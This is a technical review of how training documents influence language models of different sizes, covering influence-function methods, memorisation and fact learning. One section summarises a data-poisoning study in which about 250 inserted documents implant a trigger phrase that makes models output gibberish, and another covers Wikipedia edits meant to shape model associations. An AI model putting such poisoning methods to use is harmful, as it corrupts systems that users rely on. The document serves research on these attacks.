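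Some passages are recognisably relevant even though they don't state the fact. For the fact that the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema spoke Dutch, the top passage in C4 mentions his birth in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage is a biography of an American professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The model may have learned to associate the name with Ethiopia.

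The results also depend on how often a fact appears in the training data. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages entailed the fact, and about another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. The share of entailing passages also fell for facts that appeared at least 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous questions, such as which country "City" is in. They also suggest that the model learns very common facts early, so the gradients of passages that state them are small by the end of training. This is another reason to compare models on equally obscure questions.

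*LoRIF* (2026) describes a similar gap in OLMo-3-7B. Searching for texts that the model represents internally in a similar way to the question found texts that looked related. But in a tail-patch test, these texts raised the answer's probability much less than texts found by comparing gradients.

### Can the method hide the documents that taught a fact?

A document that taught a model a fact can rank low because of the scoring method. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. In one task, the model learned that a made-up function always returns the same value. The scoring method EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time when one document taught each fact, but when 50 documents did, only 45% of them were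 in the top 50. Keyword search still worked well.

They trace much of the problem to the standard training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. They compare it with another loss, −ln[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient has the same direction but a different size:

∇(standard loss) = (1 − p) × ∇(alternative loss)

When the model's probability for a token rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the factor 1 − p falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Once the model has learned to predict the word that states the fact, that word can therefore contribute very little to a document's score, while less relevant words that are harder to predict contribute more.

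When Yu and colleagues switched to the alternative loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In a separate test with real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by up to 30% with the standard EK-FAC scores and by up to 46% with the revised scores, so the revised rankings found documents that mattered more to the model as well as ones that looked more relevant.

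This could affect comparisons between model sizes, because a larger model usually predicts its training text with more confidence. The factor 1 − p should therefore reduce the scores of fact-stating words more at 35B than at 7B, and some documents that taught the 35B model a fact may have dropped out of its top 500 as a result. Dividing each score by the size of the document's gradient, as Ruis and colleagues did, wouldn't fully correct this, because it doesn't change the balance between words within a document. Chang and colleagues also used the standard loss, so entailing sentences ranked higher in their larger models despite this effect. Yu and colleagues tested only one model size, so how much the effect matters at 35B is unknown.

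### Facts and grammar may follow different trends

Sindlinger and colleagues found something closer to the opposite trend for one grammatical pattern. Their retraining experiments started at 68 million tokens and used a larger model for the larger amounts of text, so model size and data size grew together. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the top ten sentences contained the pattern much more often for models trained on less text. For the larger models, more of the top sentences were only related to the pattern, such as "The boy hurt his knee". The amount of training text made only a modest difference for the other three patterns.

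This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Chang and colleagues. A model can learn about reflexives from many kinds of sentence that link a pronoun to a noun, so a better model may need fewer exact examples. It can't learn an arbitrary fact, such as where someone died, from related sentences in the same way. But Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts only on models trained on about 5 billion tokens, so they can't show whether facts follow a different trend in their own models.

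Their results also suggest that dividing by the length of the gradient, as both TrackStar and their own method do, can favor short texts. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top ten sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." In a text this short, one matching name makes up most of the gradient, so the text can rank highly without saying anything about the fact. This should matter less for Ruis and colleagues, whose documents all have 512 tokens.

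## What happens when training documents are added, repeated or removed on purpose?

Larger models reproduce more of their training text and learn more from each exposure to a new fact. Researchers found this by changing the training data or by testing models on text they had trained on, so errors in influence scores can't explain the results. However, implanting one simple behaviour took about the same number of documents in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

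### Larger models reproduce more training text

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on about 500,000 passages from the models' training data. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its start, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of memorised passages by 19 percentage points. At that rate, a fivefold increase would add about 13 points, but this is an extrapolation because the 7B and 35B models are both larger than any they tested.

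Larger models are better at predicting text, but this explains only a small part of why they complete more passages. The researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which had been trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated words or common phrases.

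The researchers deliberately chose many passages that occur repeatedly, some hundreds of times, so the 40% is not a share of the whole training set. They estimate that the 6B model memorised at least 1% of its training data.

Wei and colleagues had more control with their Hubble models because they chose at random which texts to insert and how often. They then tested whether a model's loss could distinguish inserted texts from similar texts they had left out. The score is the probability that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random omitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores below are for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

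| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Test questions, 1B | Test questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

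The 8B model scored about as well with 16 copies of a text as the 1B model did with 64, and it did better on test questions. Eight times as many parameters therefore had roughly the same effect as four times as many copies.

An 8B model trained on none of the inserted texts scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the book passages, so a score of 0.54 could be chance. The table therefore doesn't show that the larger model remembers a text it saw only once.

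How well a model remembers a text also depends on when in training it sees it. Wei and colleagues trained 1B models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the texts during only part of the training. The finished model had forgotten texts inserted in the first quarter, but it remembered more of those inserted in the last quarter than when the copies were spread over the whole run. They didn't repeat this at 8B, so the experiment can't show whether larger models forget more slowly.

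### Larger models learn more from each exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, came closest to measuring the effect of a single document directly. (They are a different team from the one that developed TrackStar.) They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued the training, adding 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They measured the effect of each exposure as:

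ln p(fact, at its highest within 50 training steps) − ln p(fact, just before the exposure)

This is a change in log-probability, like influence, but it describes the short-term effect of adding a document during training, not how the document's absence would affect the finished model.

The 7B model learned more from a new passage than the 1B model did, whether the researchers showed the passage once, repeated it ten times or paraphrased it each time. 7B models learned about equally well whether they had already seen 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. The difference between the two model sizes supports the suggestion by Ruis and colleagues that a larger model learns more from the same documents, although the experiment compared 1B with 7B rather than 7B with 35B.

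Identical copies raised the probability of a fact more than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot facts learned from identical copies faster. Much of each gain faded as training continued on other text, and when the experiment ended after 2,000 steps, the two methods had led to similar gains.

If larger models learn more per exposure, their advantage should be greatest for rare facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found this pattern in models of about 200 and 400 million parameters, all trained on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as a company and its product, and compared this count with the models' accuracy, without inserting any facts themselves.

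| Type of model | Rare facts, smaller model | Rare facts, larger model | Frequent facts, smaller model | Frequent facts, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba-2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

For all four types, the larger model did better on rare facts, those with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences. On frequent facts, it did better for two types and worse for the other two.

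The researchers also fitted a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly about a fact with *x* matching sentences:

p(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A higher α means that the model learns more from each mention. It was 0.103 for the smaller Llama model and 0.120 for the larger one. According to this curve, the larger model does as well with 10 mentions as the smaller one does with 15. The first mention raises accuracy by 7.0 percentage points in the larger model and 6.1 in the smaller one, while the 101st raises it by about 0.06 points in either. These figures come from comparing different facts, so they don't directly measure the effect of adding a mention.

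*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns from inserting invented facts into the training data of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on those facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

More training text per parameter doesn't necessarily let a small model catch up with a larger one. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes Romanian and English models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The smallest had 791 training tokens per parameter and the largest had 22, but accuracy on a factual quiz still rose by about 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The larger models therefore learned more from the corpus as a whole, but quiz accuracy doesn't measure how much any one document contributed.

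### Larger models can need fewer repetitions

Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens of mostly mathematical text with general web text and varied how many times the models trained on the mathematical part. They then measured the loss on similar text that the models hadn't seen.

A 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8, but an 80-million-parameter model did better with 8, by 0.10 nats per token. At 520 million parameters, the advantage of 8 passes was about 0.5 nats per token, so the model gave the correct next token a probability about 1.7 times as high, on average, as it did with 16 passes. At this size, 8 passes gave better results in all 12 pairs of training runs.

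One likely explanation is that the larger model learns what is useful in fewer passes and then starts to memorise details that don't help with new text. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The researchers kept the proportions of the mixture fixed, so more passes also meant more web text and a longer training run.

### The same number of documents can change small and large models

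If each document has more influence on a larger model, fewer documents should be enough to change its behaviour. But if the larger model also trains on more text, each document makes up a smaller share of the corpus, which could cancel the added influence.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the combined effect in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models.

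The outcome was how much the text's perplexity, a measure of its unpredictability, rose when the phrase appeared. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents weren't enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model, so they remained effective even though their share fell more than twentyfold.

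Each document's effect may still have varied with model size. Since 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded, the number required could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between models without changing the outcome. Anthropic's published charts show some sign of such a difference. With 250 documents, the 600M model changed last and had the smallest increase, about 240, compared with between 400 and 500 for the 7B and 13B models. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

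The main comparison also cannot separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size, because the two grew together. Extra runs with the smaller models help separate the two. The behaviour appeared after about the same number of inserted documents whether a model trained on half, all or twice the usual amount of text. Diluting the documents therefore made little difference, at least over this fourfold range.

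This seems to conflict with the Hubble results, in which the 8B model memorised almost every kind of inserted text less well when the corpus was five times larger. But the tasks were very different. Each Hubble passage contained its own details, while Souly and colleagues' documents all taught the same simple behaviour. A model could forget most of what was specific to each document and still learn what they had in common. The gibberish also appeared quite suddenly once a model had seen enough documents, so the final result might have been the same even if each document had a modestly weaker effect.

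*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with four model sizes, sensitivity to the inserted data depended on how far training had progressed as well as on model size. A comparison between model sizes at one point in training may therefore not hold at another.

The fixed-count result may not extend to 35B, because Souly and colleagues tested no model above 13B. They studied simple behaviours, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found more complex ones harder to implant. In a separate experiment with a 6.9B model, the implanted behaviour weakened when training continued on ordinary text. These results don't show how many documents a model needs to learn a fact or a method of calculation.

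### Do Wikipedia edits still matter in a much larger corpus?

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) apply the idea of dilution to 125 Wikipedia edits by a group of volunteers who add information about animal welfare, such as a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens. They argue that these edits already affect the largest language models, because related documents offset most of the dilution. Their experiments used two smaller models and didn't vary model or corpus size.

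The first experiment used TrackStar to rank 72 Wikipedia sections for an 8B Llama model, 36 from the edits and 36 from other parts of the same articles. The edited sections filled 68% of the top five places for questions about animal welfare, but only 52% for other questions about the same companies and people. This shows that the model's gradients link the edits to the right subject, but not that the edits changed the model during pretraining. TrackStar can score a text that the model never trained on, and the edits were ranked against only 36 other sections.

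In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 1B Llama model on 118 edited sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They then used MAGIC, which traces each text's effect through the whole fine-tuning run. In each of five runs, the ten most influential texts for questions about animal welfare were all edited sections. Here the model did learn from the edited sections, but each was one of 236 texts rather than one of billions. The random passages were about other subjects, so any text about animal welfare might have ranked as high.

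Finally, they fine-tuned one model on the edits and another on the random passages. Perplexity on text about animal welfare was 11.9 before fine-tuning, 8.4 for the first model and 12.4 for the second. The paper's summary calls this text unseen, but according to its methods section, the first model had trained on the same sections. If the methods section is right, the result shows only that a model predicts a text better after training on it.

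The claim about much larger models is an inference. Brazilek and colleagues start from the assumption that a document's effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the corpus, then adjust for the extra weight that developers give to Wikipedia:

effect ∝ w × e / N

N is the number of training tokens, *w* is the extra weight and *e* is the number of times the model sees each article. The paper assumes that a frontier model trains on 15 trillion tokens, with *w* and *e* both equal to 3, and that its own 1B model trained on 1 trillion tokens without extra weight. The effect would be 15 / (3 × 3) ≈ 1.7 times weaker in the frontier model, instead of 15 times weaker. The paper's final estimate is 2 to 5 times weaker, but it doesn't show how it gets from 1.7 to that range.

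Several of these assumptions are doubtful. Wei and colleagues list the 1B Llama model as trained on about 9 trillion tokens, not 1 trillion. With that figure and the other assumptions unchanged, the formula implies that the edits would have an effect about five times stronger in the frontier model, so the estimate is very unreliable. More fundamentally, the effects they measured in the 1B model came from fine-tuning on 236 texts, so the estimate should not be based on the size of the model's pretraining corpus.

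The argument about related documents is more plausible, but it is about the effect of the whole group. News reports and press releases often contain the same information as the edits, and together they could teach a model to associate a company with animal welfare. Souly and colleagues showed that a group of documents with a common message can remain effective as its share of the corpus falls. Wei and colleagues found that an 8B model trained on many differently worded versions of a biography recalled details more accurately, when given the person's name, than one trained on identical copies.

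However, related documents also reduce the influence of any single edit, because the model could learn the same information from the others. Wikipedia edits should matter most when they add something few other sources mention, but in those cases there is no group of related documents to offset the dilution.

### Rewriting part of the corpus

Experiments that insert invented text can show what a model is able to learn from it, but not which existing documents it used to learn a real fact. To investigate that, researchers can change the existing documents and repeat part of the training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, set out a way to do this in three steps:

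1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly at a certain point in training.
2. Find documents from the preceding stretch of training that seem relevant to those questions.
3. Change the documents, repeat that stretch from an earlier saved version of the model, and compare the answers.

For example, researchers could edit every document that mentions both France and Paris so that the two names no longer appear together. If the model still learned that Paris is the capital of France, it must have drawn on other documents or on what it had learned earlier.

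The researchers tried to find relevant documents by looking for pairs of names and, for more complex questions, by using search methods. They conclude that existing methods of identifying them don't fully explain why a model answers correctly. This fits the evidence from TrackStar that documents can affect an answer without stating it.

Removing more documents makes an effect easier to detect but harder to interpret. Nadkarni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that removed every document that contained the paired terms from a set of questions. These documents made up 30% of the corpus. Removing that much text also changes how often words appear and which subjects the corpus covers, so a drop in accuracy could have several causes.

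Nadkarni and colleagues used the same model throughout, so their results don't show whether dependence changes with size. Making the same edits to the training data of a 7B and a 35B model would test this much more directly than comparing influence scores. Repeating only part of the training would take far less compute than retraining from scratch.

### Memorising a text is different from relying on it

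Larger models memorise more individual texts, while many of their answers depend on a large number of documents. These findings are compatible because tests of memorisation usually check whether a model can continue a text from its beginning, not whether its other answers depend on that text.

What a model can reproduce depends heavily on the prompt. In the experiments by Carlini and colleagues, the 6B model completed 33% of the passages when given the preceding 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. An ordinary question doesn't include the text that precedes a memorised passage, so a model may have memorised a web page without using it to answer. Even when a memorised text contains the answer, the model may be able to answer without it if the training data includes many similar texts, as with the copies of the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*.

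A model can also memorise a great deal about particular texts without those texts affecting most of its answers. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from several standard tests into the training data, and the models often answered those exact questions better afterwards. They generally did no better on other questions from the same tests, apart from small improvements on two tests, and they sometimes did worse on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense reasoning about sentences.

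In other cases, a model may learn a general rule because it remembers individual examples. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the larger models could solve new examples of the rarer tasks, so they had not only memorised the answers. When the researchers grouped the same number of examples into batches separated by longer gaps, the models learned less. In a simpler regression experiment, such gaps did far more harm to small models, which had forgotten most of what they had learned by the time the next batch arrived. A larger model's general ability can therefore come from many examples, even though it remembered each of them better than a small model would have.

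## What makes influence scores hard to compare between model sizes?

Experiments that change the training data don't need influence scores, but none of them compared a 7B model with a 35B one. That comparison still depends on the scores that Ruis and colleagues calculated, and scores that are useful within one model can be misleading when compared with another model's. If the curvature estimate for the 35B model were twice the correct value in every direction, all of its scores would be half their correct size. Its ranking of documents would stay the same, but the ratio between its scores and the 7B model's would be wrong by a factor of two.

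Each score per nat combines four quantities: the gradient of the answer, the inverse curvature, the gradient of the document and the number of nats in the answer. All four depend on the model, so any of them can change with model size for reasons unrelated to how much the answer depends on the document.

### Dividing by nats

Suppose a document adds 0.02 to the log-probability of an answer in both models, but the answer contains 20 nats for the 7B model and 8 for the 35B model. The score per nat is then 0.001 in the smaller model and 0.0025 in the larger one, which is 2.5 times higher even though the document has the same influence in both. These numbers are invented to illustrate a possibility. If the larger model wrote longer or less predictable answers, dividing by nats would lower its scores instead.

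A model's confidence also affects raw scores and scores per nat differently. Take an answer of one token. The model gives every possible token a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. If a document raises the right token's logit by a small amount δ, the log-probability rises by about δ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The score per nat is therefore:

δ(1 − p) / (−ln p)

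The table shows the result when the document raises the logit by 0.1 each time.

| Probability of the answer | Nats | Influence | Influence per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

When the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the raw influence falls to a fifth of its earlier value, but the influence per nat rises by about a third. This matters for the apparent conflict between the two main studies because Grosse and colleagues used raw scores and Ruis and colleagues used scores per nat. If larger models are more confident about their answers, the difference in units alone would push larger models' scores down in the first study and up in the second.

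The effect is probably too small to explain all of the 1.9-fold increase for factual questions. The score per nat would more than double only if the probability rose from about 0.1 to 0.9, and a model rarely assigns such a low probability to words it generated. A common divisor also can't explain why positive and negative factual scores changed in opposite directions. Comparing raw scores for the shared questions would show how much of the increase comes from the unit.

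### Different answers to the same question

When asked for the common name of a housefly's larva, the 7B model put "maggot" in quotation marks, while the 35B model wrote "a maggot" without them. A page that introduces terms in quotation marks could support the 7B model's answer more than the 35B model's, regardless of the page's topic. Such differences in wording could lower the correlation between the models' scores and also make the scores larger or smaller.

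The same model can also word its answer to a question in different ways. The paper prints two different answers from the 7B model to the question about the line through (79, 47) and (80, 25). One starts with a numbered list of steps, and the other starts with the formula for a slope, as the 35B model's printed answers to slope questions do. The paper also prints two answers from the 7B model about the world's tallest mountain, one with the height in feet only and the other with metres as well. A comparison based on one answer per model therefore depends partly on which answer each model happened to give.

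Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording by scoring both answers in both models. The invented scores below show why this would help.

| Text scored | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| The 7B model's answer | 10 | 12 |
| The 35B model's answer | 16 | 19 |

If each model is scored only on its own answers, the smaller model scores 10 and the larger one 19, which is 1.9 times as high. But when both are scored on the same text, the larger model's score is only about 1.2 times as high, so most of the difference comes from how the answers are worded. Scoring both models' answers to the 36 shared questions would take 72 queries per model, which is within the limit of about 80 that Ruis and colleagues could fit in memory.

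### A coarser approximation for the larger model

Each of EK-FAC's small curvature tables is split into two blocks for the 7B model and four for the 35B model, and the entries outside the blocks are set to zero. If the blocks are equal in size, this keeps half of the entries for the 7B model and a quarter for the 35B model.

The accuracy of this approximation was tested on a model with 124 million parameters, using 32 passages as queries and 4,656 training examples. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those from the fuller calculation when it used two blocks, and 0.93 when it used four. If the approximation were equally accurate in the large models, and the two models' errors were unrelated, identical true influences would produce scores with a correlation of about 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.88. The actual correlation between the 7B and 35B scores was 0.02, so the approximation would have to be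 far less accurate at full size to explain the difference.

The check can't show whether the scores have the right size, though, because halving every score would leave the correlation unchanged. A table for two parameters shows what can go wrong:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Parameter 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

The curvature is 1.9 when the two parameters move in the same direction and 0.1 when they move in opposite directions. Setting the two entries of 0.9 to zero makes the curvature 1 in every direction. Because the method divides by curvature, a document that affects the answer by moving the parameters in opposite directions then gets a tenth of its correct score, while one that moves them in the same direction gets 1.9 times its correct score.

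Dropping entries lowers the average inverse curvature over the two directions from 5.3 to 1, so it tends to make scores too small overall. By this reasoning, the coarser approximation is more likely to understate the 35B model's scores than to exaggerate them. But it would tend to exaggerate them if most influence acted through directions of high curvature.

Ruis and colleagues also fitted both models' curvature on the same 100,000 documents, although the 35B model required estimating more than four times as many numbers. This is probably a smaller problem than it looks, because each eigenvalue is an average over all 100,000 documents in either model. If the gradients followed a normal distribution, an eigenvalue's typical error would be only about 0.4%. The eigenvectors may be harder to estimate for larger matrices.

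Damping could matter more. Ruis and colleagues presumably followed Grosse and colleagues in setting the damping term λ to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, so λ varies between models. Suppose a document acts through a direction with a curvature of 0.02 in both models, and its gradient matches the answer's equally well in both. If the layer's average eigenvalue is 0.2, the method divides by 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. If the average is 1, it divides by 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12, and the score is a third as large.

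λ is also part of the proximal Bregman response function, so influence scores for two models with different average curvature are based on slightly different counterfactuals. The direction of any bias is unknown, but repeating the comparison with several values of λ would show whether the ratio of 1.9 depends on λ.

Low-rank compression of the answers' gradients is a lesser concern, since it caused almost no error even at 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues point out that, before the method multiplies a layer's gradient by the inverse curvature, the gradient needs at most one pair of vectors per token of text. Compression could therefore lose more for a long worked solution than for a one-line fact, but this would affect the comparison between sizes mainly if one model wrote much longer answers.

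### Irrelevant documents with large gradients

A document can get a high score because its gradient points in the same direction as the answer's, or because its gradient is very large. Suppose the answer's gradient has a length of 1 after the adjustment for curvature. A relevant document with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 scores 0.1. An irrelevant document with a gradient of length 20 and a cosine similarity of 0.006 scores 0.12, so it ranks higher.

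This may be why the page about a lunar eclipse ranked first for one of the 35B model's slope questions. Ruis and colleagues noticed irrelevant documents at 35B but not at 7B, and they connect these to earlier reports of unrelated texts with large gradients in the rankings of large models. Nobody has established whether these texts are errors. Grosse and colleagues left a similar question open for passages whose influence came from only a few tokens.

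Ruis and colleagues divided influence scores by gradient size when they searched the top documents, but the comparisons of magnitude, concentration and correlation use scores without this division. If more documents with large gradients affected the 35B model, they would lower its correlation with the 7B model and make influence look more concentrated.

Large gradients would also increase both the most positive and the most negative scores, because a chance match is as likely to be negative as positive. The slope questions fit this pattern, with average ratios of 1.3 for positive scores and 1.53 for negative ones. But on the factual questions, positive scores nearly doubled while negative ones shrank. Noise from large gradients is therefore a plausible explanation for the increase in the slope scores, but a poor one for the increase in positive scores on the factual questions.

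Dividing by gradient size everywhere would make the rankings cleaner, but the scores would no longer estimate a change in log-probability and would lack the information needed to compare magnitudes between model sizes.

### Fine-tuning comes between the document and the answer

The method estimates how a document would shift the base model's parameters, then calculates how the same shift would change the fine-tuned model's answer. Ruis and colleagues list this as one of their approximations, since it assumes that fine-tuning does not alter the shift. They used the fine-tuned models because these follow instructions much better, and they cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has.

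Fine-tuning could nevertheless erase part of a document's effect. Suppose a document would shift one parameter of the 7B model by 0.10, and fine-tuning then moves that parameter 30% of the way towards a value that suits the fine-tuning examples. Only 0.07 of the shift survives, so the estimated influence is 43% too high. If fine-tuning moved a similar parameter in the 35B model only 10% of the way, 0.09 would survive, and the estimate would be 11% too high. A measured 35B-to-7B influence ratio of 1.9 would then correspond to a true ratio of about 2.4. If fine-tuning erased more in the 35B model, the true ratio would be below 1.9. It is not known in which model fine-tuning erases more.

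Grosse and colleagues avoided this mismatch by calculating everything on pretrained models. Their results cover only what pretraining contributed before fine-tuning, but they are easier to compare across model sizes.

### A small sample of a large corpus

The 5 million sampled documents contain about 2.5 billion tokens. Assuming the whole corpus has 1 trillion tokens, the sample includes about one document in 400. The table shows how often such a sample would miss every document that an answer depends on.

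| Documents that the answer depends on | Chance that the sample contains none | Expected number of the 16 shared factual questions with at least one in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 77.9% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 14.7 |

If a typical fact depended on 100 documents, the sample would include at least one of them for only three or four of the shared factual questions. The average ratio between the models would then mostly reflect documents that matter little to the answers.

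Both models are scored on the same documents, so a page missing from the sample is absent from both rankings and doesn't directly favour either model. But if the larger model's additional dependence is on rare texts, as the experiments by Huang and colleagues would suggest, the sample would miss much of it, and the study would understate how much dependence increases with model size.

Sampling distorts the comparison less if scores follow a power law all the way to the top of the full ranking. The best document in a one-in-400 sample would rank about 400th in the whole corpus. Its score would be 13% of the true top document's with the slope of −0.34 measured for correct factual answers at 7B, and 15% with the slope of −0.32 at 35B. Sampling would therefore raise the 35B-to-7B ratio of top scores by only about 13%, and it wouldn't change the slopes. A few documents that score far above the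 rest would break this pattern, and the sample would probably miss them.

Grosse and colleagues fitted power laws to estimate how many passages they needed to scan. For most of their queries, they expected a scan of about 5 million passages to include ten at least as influential as the ten best found by a keyword filter. A scan of that size is reasonable for seeing what kinds of text are influential, but it may miss the few pages that taught a model an obscure fact.

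Ruis and colleagues mainly answer the concern about missing documents by arguing that simple arithmetic shouldn't require rare texts. This defends their conclusions about mathematics well. The argument is much weaker for facts, which may well depend on a handful of pages, and it doesn't address the comparison between model sizes.

Sindlinger and colleagues worked around this problem in their tests of facts by using one fixed sample of 5 million sentences and adding, for each fact, all the sentences they had identified as supporting it. The same approach would work for comparing model sizes, provided the researchers could search the whole corpus.

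### One training run of each size

Comparing one 7B model with one 35B model can't separate the effect of size on their scores from chance variation between runs. The small regression example from Mlodozeniec and colleagues doesn't show how large that variation would be here.

If repeating a training run typically multiplied or divided an answer's average score by 1.5, the scores from two runs of the same size would typically differ by a factor of about 1.8, nearly as much as the 1.9-fold difference between the 7B and 35B models for factual questions. If this variation were independent for each question, averaging over 16 questions would reduce the typical difference between runs to a factor of about 1.15, well below 1.9. But if all of a run's scores moved together, for example because that run ended in a flatter region of the loss landscape, averaging over questions wouldn't help.

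Chance differences between runs could raise or lower the ratio, but they would tend to lower the correlation.

### Two controlled evaluations from late 2026

Researchers can't retrain a 35B model enough times to check its influence scores, but two recent studies retrained small models to test whether influence functions find the training sentences a model depended on.

In the tests that Sindlinger and colleagues published in November 2026, the sought-after sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten for one grammatical pattern but at most 35% for facts. These figures depend on information that an ordinary question doesn't provide. For every correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", the researchers had an incorrect partner, such as "The boy hurt herself". They ranked each training sentence *z* by the difference between its influences on the two:

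ΔI(z) = I(z, correct) − I(z, incorrect)

The subtraction cancels influence on the words that the two sentences share. Influence on the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking for facts and for two of the four grammatical patterns, but not for reflexives or for words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative. The scores from Ruis and colleagues measure influence on a single answer, so they could include a good deal of influence on its shared or incidental wording.

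The best method was K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, for all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar for facts. Comparing gradients without curvature was consistently the weakest method. For reflexives, the top ten sentences from an ordinary keyword search all had the right pattern.

The test of facts was narrow. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on corpus-supported facts by only 3.7 percentage points (from 18.8%) in one model and 3.2 points (from 20.5%) in the other. The test required facts that the full model answered correctly and the model trained without the sentences didn't, and only 52 facts in the first model and 261 in the second qualified.

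A month earlier, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether influential sentences still matter when they don't contain the pattern in question. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in the same order, varying only the starting parameters. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences, excluded those that directly contained the pattern, and took the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

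They then retrained each model without those sentences. For comparison, they retrained it without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

The influential sentences were also specific to each pattern. Removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those for another pattern lowered it by only 0.3. Most influential sentences resembled their pattern more in structure than in vocabulary. For example, one test checks whether a model chooses "themselves" or "itself" when a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. An influential sentence for it was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray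 themselves", which has the reflexive pronoun but no relative clause.

This is strong evidence that the top of an influence ranking can contain texts that matter even when they don't look like direct evidence, which makes the unfamiliar documents in the 7B and 35B rankings harder to dismiss as noise. The result held for five sets of starting parameters, which suggests that chance doesn't dominate the effects of large groups of sentences. However, the result doesn't extend to single documents. Dai and colleagues also note that it doesn't show whether the scores predict how large an effect will be, and comparing magnitudes between model sizes requires scores that do.

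Their results also complicate comparisons between weaker and stronger models. When the influential sentences were missing, the models generally lost more accuracy on patterns they had learned less well (rank correlation −0.78). If this also applies to facts, a 7B model could appear to depend more on certain documents than a 35B model because it has learned the facts less securely. This bias would work against the increase that Ruis and colleagues found. It would also mean that comparisons should match questions by how well each model knows the answer.

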